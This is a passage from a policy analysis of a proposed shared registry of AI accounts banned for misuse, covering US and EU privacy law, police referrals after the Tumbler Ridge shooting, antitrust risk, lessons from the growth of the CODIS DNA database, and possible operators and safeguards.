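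A registry that developers checked before accepting a new customer would look much like one of those lists. Making the operator a nonprofit would not help, because the Act expressly covers cooperative nonprofits. A registry that compared only existing flags would have a better defence, since both companies would already suspect the person before the match. But if B then closed the account because of the match, a court might decide that B had used the registry to review a customer's account, which the Act also covers. No court seems to have ruled on a list like this.

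The Act exempts a company's report of its own dealings with a customer, so A could probably tell B directly what Mark Evans had done on A's service. The operator could not rely on that exemption, and neither could B if it passed A's report on to developer C.

Coverage would help people a developer had wrongly flagged. If B turned away the nurse who inherited Mark Evans's phone number, it would have to tell her it had relied on the registry. The operator would have to show her its file and usually investigate her complaint within 30 days. Wilful violations cost $100 to $1,000 per person, plus any punitive damages and legal fees. If the operator wilfully denied these rights to all 3,000 innocent people in the earlier worked example, it could owe them up to $3 million, excluding punitive damages and fees. Business accounts would probably fall outside the Act, which protects consumers.

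### Telling the police

The rules are fairly clear when the police ask first. OpenAI (2025) requires at least a subpoena before it gives American authorities account records, and a warrant for conversations. The request must also identify the account unambiguously, and OpenAI normally tells the user before it complies. A record number from a registry would be enough to identify the account, so police who obtained a list of matches could specify which accounts they wanted.

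A developer needs an exception to approach the police itself. The emergency exception, in the text on FindLaw, applies when the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay". It permits disclosure but does not require it.

The emergency exception covers only disclosure to a government body, so A cannot use it to show B a threatening conversation. The Act also defines government bodies as American federal, state and local ones, so the exception does not clearly cover sending conversations to a foreign police force. An American developer worried about someone in Canada would take less legal risk by telling the FBI, which could tell the Canadian police.

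#### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

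OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, O’Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had detected the account, and a human reviewer considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed.

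By the time of the letter, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria, and promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, keeps the flexible criteria but still describes the test as an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

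British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), and several victims and families have brought their own cases. The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to hand over documents, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court. In June the Canadian government introduced a bill that would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and create crisis protocols for cases involving violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney later said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant that bill or a new one, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

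The case is a hard test for leaving disclosure to the contributor, because OpenAI alone held the evidence and decided not to share it. Eight months later, it would have made the opposite decision on the same account. If each developer set its own threshold, whether the police heard about someone would depend on which chatbot that person used.

A registry would probably not have changed the outcome. Nothing public suggests that another developer had flagged the attacker, and both accounts were at OpenAI, which failed to connect them even though it held the data on both.

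If a second developer had also flagged her, a match could at least have prompted both companies to review her case again. But the law might have stopped them from showing each other the conversations, and the police might have been the only people who could lawfully see both sets. A registry could require that when two flags for violence match, each developer reconsiders within a day whether to tell the police and records its reasons. Each developer would still make its own decision, but could not base it only on one reviewer's first impression.

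Lower reporting thresholds also harm people. Suppose a developer's reviewers examine 5,000 worrying accounts, five of which belong to people who will attack someone. With a strict threshold, the developer might send the police 100 names, including two of the attackers. With a looser one, it might send 2,000 names, including four. The police would have a chance to stop two more attacks, but the developer would also report 1,898 more people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. Lawsuits over missed warnings give developers a strong reason to choose the looser threshold.

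### When European law treats a record as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone the holder can identify. Whether it covers a record with a scrambled phone number and no name therefore depends largely on who holds the record.

The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked the bank's shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not match the codes to names. Some shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

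On 4 September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided two points that bear on a registry. First, pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people. Second, the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the original holder can identify them. The SRB could identify the authors, so it should have told them about Deloitte, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them too. The Court was interpreting the data protection law for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

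Developer A knows who its user is, or at least which account the record describes, so the record it uploads is personal data for A. A would have to tell users in advance that it shares flags with a registry. The registry operator has a stronger argument that the codes it holds are anonymous, provided it has no access to the key and no realistic way to get it. That argument would be weaker if the records also described behaviour, because such details can identify a person.

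Before a match, A's record is a code that developer B cannot connect to anyone. After the match, B knows that the code belongs to a phone number in its own files, so it now holds personal data about a customer, including the fact that another company suspects them of fraud.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if someone else could. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject this change because they thought it would narrow the law too far. The proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act that took effect in July. The Court's test applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text. Under either test, the information would be personal data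 for B once it had a match.

#### Flags as data about offences

A developer also needs a legal ground for sharing. The GDPR accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but a company must weigh it against the rights of the people affected. Article 10 is a bigger obstacle because it lets companies process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law allows it and protects the people concerned.

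A record labelled "fraud" alleges a crime even if nobody has been convicted, and countries differ on whether a suspicion counts as data about an offence. Dutch courts say a well-founded suspicion does. Banks and insurers in the Netherlands nonetheless share a register of suspected fraudsters, under rules approved by the Dutch data protection authority. An employee who checks a customer learns only that there is an entry. The security department then asks the institution that made the entry for details. This system is close to the CODIS model, but it covers one industry in one country, and Dutch courts expect more than a reasonable suspicion before a bank lists anyone.

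Changing the label would not always help. "Influence operation" often describes conduct that isn't a crime, so Article 10 might not apply. But a record that someone wrote propaganda for a particular party could reveal their political opinions, which the GDPR protects even more strictly.

### When sharing flags becomes a boycott

Under American antitrust law, courts judge most agreements between competitors by their effects but treat a few kinds as illegal outright. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal outright, as a Lawfare article on proposals to pause AI development explains. A joint refusal to serve someone can be too, especially when powerful companies use it to shut out a rival.

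In 1925 the US Supreme Court upheld an arrangement much like a registry. Cement makers had promised builders a fixed price for the cement a particular job required. When prices rose, some builders signed contracts with several makers for the same job and took far more cement than they needed for it. The makers began telling each other about these contracts and about customers who paid late. The Court found this lawful because the makers were protecting themselves from fraud and had not agreed on how to treat the customers.

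AI developers would be in a similar legal position if they shared flags and each decided separately what to do. If they agreed that a match must lead to a ban, they would be agreeing to refuse service together. The rule that B reviews the evidence for itself would therefore protect developers from antitrust claims and users from copied mistakes.

Flags for distillation carry the most legal risk. Most banned users are customers, but Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu make competing models. If American developers coordinated to cut them off, a Chinese company could argue that its rivals had organised a boycott in the name of security. The developers could reply, as the cement makers did, that they were exchanging facts about fraud, in this case the use of fake accounts and shell companies.

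In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Sharing flags is different because it would not delay any model. But a company's lawyers may still hesitate over a permanent channel between rivals when public statements were enough to start a lawsuit.

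Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special antitrust exemption for companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another argued that regulators have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition for safety. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

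Developers have little guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration and asked for views on new ones in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Several of the Chamber's experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not stop private lawsuits. A registry with written rules would suit the review process better than an open-ended pause, because the department could see exactly what members would exchange.

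European competition law also has a close precedent, a 2006 Court of Justice ruling on a Spanish register that let lenders check whether borrowers had unpaid debts. The court held that such a register does not normally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot see which rival supplied the information, and every lender can join on equal terms. An AI registry could be open to every developer on equal terms. It would have trouble meeting the first condition, because a few companies dominate the market for the best models, and its design would violate the second, because A and B have to contact each other. Failing these conditions would not make the registry illegal, but the developers might have to show that its benefits outweighed any harm to competition.

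### A match between Paris and San Francisco

Return to the match between Mark Evans and Laura Stone, and put developer A in Paris and developer B in San Francisco. As far as the sign-up details show, Evans lives in Lyon and Stone in Ohio. The case might go like this:

1. Before A uploads anything, it has to have told its users about the registry and found a basis in French law for handling data about offences. French law lets companies process such data to pursue legal action as victims, but the victims here are investors. If A's lawyers find no other basis, A cannot upload the record and B never hears about Evans.
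2. If A does find one, the phone numbers match and both companies receive a notice. The notice gives B personal data about A's user, so A also needs a lawful way to send such data to the United States. It could use the EU–US data agreement if B has signed up to it, or standard contract clauses that the European Commission has approved.
3. A sends the dates of activity, the type of scam and three web addresses. It leaves out the name, because B can check the match without it. B can search its own accounts for the three addresses without disclosing anything.
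4. B may send back the dates when Stone used her account. To confirm that she built the same websites, B would have to reveal what was in her conversations, so it relies on a clause in its terms in which she consented to such sharing.
5. The websites agree, and the companies confirm the match. B closes Stone's account on its own evidence. A now holds new information about Evans from B, and normally has to tell him within a month, though it can wait if telling him would seriously impair the investigation.

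If A wanted to know who Stone was, the Stored Communications Act would let B hand over her name and payment details, because A is not a government body. A would find it harder to justify giving Evans's name to B. American law protects conversations much more strongly than names, while the GDPR protects both. The developers should therefore agree in advance to exchange only what both legal systems allow. Otherwise A, the European company, will receive names that it cannot give in return.

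A match could raise the same questions even if both developers were American. OpenAI, for example, serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company that operates under Irish law.

The police would still not be involved. B cannot use the emergency exception because nobody's life is in danger, or the exception for protecting its own property because none is at stake. Unless the consent clause also covers the police, B will probably have to wait for an investor to complain and for American police to get a warrant. French police can demand A's records under French law, but they may need a formal government-to-government request for B's.

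If Evans had instead threatened to kill someone in Lyon, A might have to report him. The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that store users' content to tell the authorities when they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety, and A's chatbot may count as such a service. US federal law would generally let B, which holds the same threat in San Francisco, stay silent.

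## Who would run the registry, and what would keep its use from widening?

Even with the law settled, someone would have to decide which developers could join, what counted as misuse and who else could search the index. CODIS offers the best evidence of how such decisions change. Its national index still holds no names, but it now covers millions of people who had not been convicted when officers took their DNA.

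### How CODIS grew

*National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025* (Pryor, Ranka and colleagues, 2025) lists 441,181 offender profiles in December 2000. Six years later there were also 54,313 profiles from people who had been arrested, and by February 2024 the number of arrestee profiles had grown to about five million.

DNA collection expanded more slowly to immigration detainees. In 2005 Congress authorised the federal government to take DNA from noncitizens it detained. A 2008 rule made collection compulsory, but let the secretary of homeland security exempt detainees when sampling them was impractical. The Department of Justice's *DNA-Sample Collection From Immigration Detainees* (2020) removed that exemption. The department correctly told critics that it was not creating a new duty to collect DNA, but the number of samples then rose to more than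 50,000 a month, seven times the earlier volume, according to the FBI's 2027 budget request (2026). Removing one exemption was enough to expand collection without another vote in Congress.

Detainees made up about 0.2% of the offender index before the change and more than 17% by December 2025, according to updated figures in Georgetown Law's *Raiding the Genome* (2024). The detainee total grew by 995,123 in 2025, but the FBI was receiving only about 40,000 samples a month in fiscal 2025, or 480,000 a year, while working through a backlog of 1.8 million. Much of the growth therefore came from people sampled earlier, and Georgetown's estimate that the government now takes DNA from nearly a million people a year is probably too high. Its projection that detainees could exceed a third of the index by 2030 assumes the 2025 pace continues.

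#### The case for adding more people

The Department of Justice's main example was Raphael Resendez-Ramirez, the "Railway Killer", who is thought to have committed at least seven murders in the United States between 1997 and 1999. During roughly the same period, American officers detained him and sent him back to Mexico eight times. If they had matched his DNA to one of the murders, they could have held him for trial. Holding someone on a DNA match depends on getting the result before the person is released, which the backlog made less likely.

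Being in a database may also discourage people from committing crimes. Anker, Doleac and Landersø found in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* that registering Danish offenders' DNA cut reoffending in the following year by up to 42%. Doleac's earlier study of seven American states found smaller reductions over five years, 17% for violent offenders and 6% for serious property offenders, according to Popular Science's *DNA databases may deter criminals, but at what cost?*. We can't infer much about immigration detainees from either result. An AI registry could deter only people who knew about it and could not easily change their phone number.

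Arrest samples do produce leads. Indiana State Police's *CODIS Stats* (2025) lists 2,495 hits from about 172,000 arrest samples and 8,115 from about 310,000 conviction samples. That is roughly one hit for every 69 arrest samples and one for every 38 conviction samples. But Indiana began collecting arrest samples only in 2018, 22 years after it started with convictions, so the arrest samples have had much less time to produce matches.

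#### What critics object to

Senator Ron Wyden (2025) objected that immigration officers need no judge's approval to detain noncitizens, and could apparently detain someone just to take their DNA. In 2013, the Supreme Court upheld DNA collection from people arrested for serious crimes, largely because it helped identify them at booking. But in March 2025, a lawyer at the immigration enforcement agency ICE wrote that the "primary purpose" of its authority to collect DNA was to build a national database for solving crimes, Biometric Update reported.

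The same article reports that between January 2025 and January 2026, border officers sent the FBI profiles from 492 children under 14, the agencies' own minimum age, including one four-year-old. American citizens have also sued over DNA that federal agents allegedly took from them at protests and during a raid. Such collection predates the current administration; Georgetown Law's *Raiding the U.S. Citizen Genome* (2025) draws on data from the Biden years.

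Leaving names out of CODIS did not limit whose profiles the government added, why it wanted them or how long it kept them. The use of an AI registry could widen in the same way. If the registry's operator agreed, an immigration agency could scramble the phone numbers of a million visa applicants and search the registry for matches, without anyone adding a name to it.

### When a name goes out without a full match

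After a partial match, a CODIS laboratory may release the name of someone who almost certainly did not leave the DNA, because a close relative of that person might have left it.

The FBI requires the crime laboratory to consult its lawyers and the prosecutor. The profile must also come from one person and include at least the original 13 loci, and the result must pass statistical tests for kinship. The offender's laboratory then decides under its own state's law, and nobody can overrule it.

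*CODIS Familial Requests* (2024), North Carolina's procedure for deliberately searching for relatives, ends with police receiving the name of an offender or arrestee whose relative may be the culprit. Laboratories in a national survey, *Study of Familial DNA Searching Policies and Practices*, thought the method had potential, but it had produced only a few convictions. The laboratories also set looser entry criteria for partial matches than for deliberate searches.

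Near misses, such as two accounts that used the same device but have different phone numbers, would create a similar temptation in a misuse registry. The second account might belong to the offender or to a flatmate. A developer should treat a near miss as a reason to look for more evidence in its own files, and should not disclose the second account holder's name.

### San Francisco's separate database

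The FBI's rules apply to the national index, but police can keep DNA databases outside it. In 2016 San Francisco police took a woman's DNA while investigating a sexual assault against her. In late 2021 they arrested her after a search of the police laboratory's own database linked her to a burglary, according to CBS News' *Woman sues San Francisco after DNA retained in sexual assault case*.

The local database may have held thousands of victims' profiles alongside suspects', according to the digital rights group EFF. San Francisco's police chief, Bill Scott, replied that the department's policies had passed legal review and met state and national forensic standards, according to KQED's *SF Police Use DNA From Rape Exams to Identify Suspects*. He also promised to end the practice if the allegation proved true. In May 2022 the city's supervisors restricted the storage of victims' DNA outside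 the national system and ordered police to delete what they had kept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A woman was arrested using DNA from her rape kit* (2022).

The national index would have excluded a victim's sample, but that did not protect her from a local search. Similarly, a developer could keep its own list of everyone who had ever matched in the AI registry, including people it later cleared, and check new customers against it. The registry's agreement would have to cover these private lists, and auditors would need access to the developers' own systems to look for them.

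### Three possible operators

An industry body, a government agency or an independent trustee could run the registry. The trustee would run the index but hold only one share of the secret key:

| Operator | Who could compel access | Who could audit it | Could small developers join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Courts and authorities where it operates | Auditors chosen by its members, unless its rules say otherwise | Not under the Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria |
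| Government agency | Its own government, perhaps without a court order | An inspector general and the legislature | Yes, if the law lets them |
| Independent trustee | Courts, but its share of the key would be useless alone | An outside auditor named in its charter | Yes, if its charter lets them |

#### An industry body

The Frontier Model Forum already has a confidential channel between rivals and lawyers who know the antitrust problems. But the Forum's *Membership* requires member firms to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and only six companies belong. Someone banned by all six could move to a smaller developer that had never heard of them. The Forum could open a registry to non-members, but its members would still write the rules, including any rule on flagging competitors for distillation.

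Another industry group could try to run the registry instead. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance was planning a Shared AI Findings Exchange. A registry of flagged accounts would go further than this plan to share findings about threats.

#### A government agency

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre, a term that usually means an office where several agencies pool intelligence. If a government ran the registry, small developers could have a right to join, and abuse could be a crime, as it is with CODIS.

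But American developers could not just start uploading to one. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a scrambled phone number may well count as an account record that developers cannot volunteer to the government. Congress would probably have to write an exception. It could limit the registry's purposes in the same law, but CODIS shows how much an agency can later change by regulation. Developers and users in other countries would also have reason to distrust an index that American investigators could reach from inside the government.

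#### An independent trustee

Suppose turning a phone number into a code requires two of three shares. The trustee holds one, a university in another country holds the second, and a civil liberties group in a third country holds the last. A court that seized the trustee's share and the whole index still couldn't check a list of phone numbers against the index.

This protects the index from bulk searches but not from every court order. The trustee can see which developers' records have matched, so police could demand the list of matches and then ask a developer for the name behind a record number. The trustee could not delete the list, because it needs to know whom to notify when a developer withdraws a flag. A court might also order a developer to run a search on the police's behalf, and the key holders would process the search without knowing whose number it was.

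A trustee is still the best choice, because widening the registry's use could require several organisations to agree. If the trustee wanted to admit an immigration agency, the other two key holders could refuse to process the agency's requests. But a trustee that depended on fees from three large developers might find it hard to suspend one of them. A trustee might also lack the legal authority to handle the data, as Europol did with FIU.net.

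### Safeguards that outsiders could test

The operator's promise to use the registry responsibly would be impossible to check. These rules are specific enough for an outsider to find out whether the operator and the developers had followed them:

| Safeguard | How someone could test it |
|---|---|
| A closed list of misuse categories, each with a written definition | Compare a random sample of case files with the definitions |
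| Outside audits before a developer joins and every two years afterwards | Check the published date of each developer's last audit |
| A log of every upload and search, with a case number and a reason | Ask for the case files behind a random sample of entries |
| Set penalties, from a fine to suspension | Compare audit findings with the published list of penalties |
| Public counts of records, searches, matches and confirmed hits | Recalculate the totals from the logs |
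| An end date for the whole registry | Try to search it the next day |

An audit shows only whether developers are following the current rules. A CODIS auditor would have no reason to reject most detainee profiles, because the law allows them, so the list of categories needs separate protection. The registry could require public notice, a new privacy assessment and the consent of every key holder for any new category. It could also apply the category only to flags made after the category was added.

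CODIS has a useful procedure for laboratories that fail an audit. The FBI can suspend a laboratory, decide which of its records must come out of the index and require it to warn other affected laboratories. The laboratory has two weeks to appeal to a board. State and local laboratories hold eight of the board's 12 seats, but a member from the laboratory that is appealing cannot vote. An AI registry should give some seats on its board to people from outside the industry, because the developers might all prefer looser rules.

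#### What to publish

The FBI's main public measure of CODIS is the number of investigations it has helped. *NDIS Statistics* (2012) lists more than 180,000 by August 2012. The count reflects the benefits of CODIS but doesn't show who is in the index or how often matches fail.

Pryor and colleagues had to rebuild the national history from 11,359 archived copies of web pages, because the FBI published only snapshots. Only 29 states gave totals for arrestees. The FBI also doesn't say which agency contributed each profile, so Georgetown had to estimate ICE's share by subtraction.

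A registry should publish figures for each developer and category every quarter and keep the old ones online. The figures should include the number of matches that staff rejected, searches that found nothing and requests from governments. For rare categories such as biological weapons, yearly totals would be safer.

#### Making the end date real

The FBI's manual reprints an advisory commission's recommendation to formally review the storage of DNA samples within five years. A recommended review is easy to postpone because the system keeps running without it.

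A registry could instead run for three years and then stop unless an outside evaluator had published a report and the key holders had agreed to continue. If they did not agree, they would delete their shares of the key. Nobody could then turn a new phone number into a code, so the index could no longer be searched. Developers would still know the codes for numbers they had already uploaded.

Developers may not invest in staff and software for a registry that could close in three years. The 2015 cybersecurity law has a similar problem because Congress has been extending it for short periods. A renewal decision six months before the deadline would give developers time to prepare.

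### Uploading too much or too little

A developer that fears being blamed for a missed warning has a reason to upload every doubtful case. It might also skip human review to save money and send its automated bans straight to the registry. For example, a million unreviewed bans with a 5% error rate would add 50,000 mistaken flags, while 10,000 reviewed serious cases with a 1% error rate would add only 100.

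A company also has good reasons to upload nothing. Each flag takes staff time, could lead to a lawsuit and reveals something about the company's customers to a rival, while most of the benefit goes to other developers.

Letting developers search only if they contribute, as EPRIS does with countries, would discourage free riding. But if the rule set a minimum number of flags, a developer could meet it by uploading weak ones. A better test would be whether it had uploaded the cases that fitted the registry's definitions. Auditors could sample 200 of its recent bans for serious misuse and count how many of the qualifying cases it had uploaded. They could also sample 200 of its uploads and count the mistakes.

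Fines should be highest for inventing flags and hiding errors. If an honest mistake carried the same fine as an invented flag, participants would be safest sharing nothing.

Small developers would struggle most with the cost of review. CODIS requires each laboratory to employ at least two full-time qualified DNA analysts, and a similar rule would be hard for an AI company with 15 staff to meet. Several small developers could share a team of accredited reviewers, provided the team kept each developer's customer data separate. Fees could depend on revenue, so that the largest companies paid for most of the audits.

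### People who run their own models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without an account, so a registry would miss these users even if every developer joined.

The registry could still cover some use of open-weight models. Many people reach these models through hosting companies, which have accounts and payment details and could join as contributors. A company that only rents out computers could contribute less, because it may know who the customer is but not what they are asking the model to do.

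Stricter bans might also push more people towards local models. If matches fell after the registry's first year, fewer people might be misusing AI, or the more capable offenders might have moved to local models. The smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi makes the second explanation plausible.

This gap would probably become the main argument for widening the registry. Somebody would propose adding everyone who downloaded a powerful model or rented enough computing power to run one. Most of them would be researchers, businesses and hobbyists under no suspicion. The rules should require documented misuse for every record from the start, and specify that downloading a model or renting computing power does not count.
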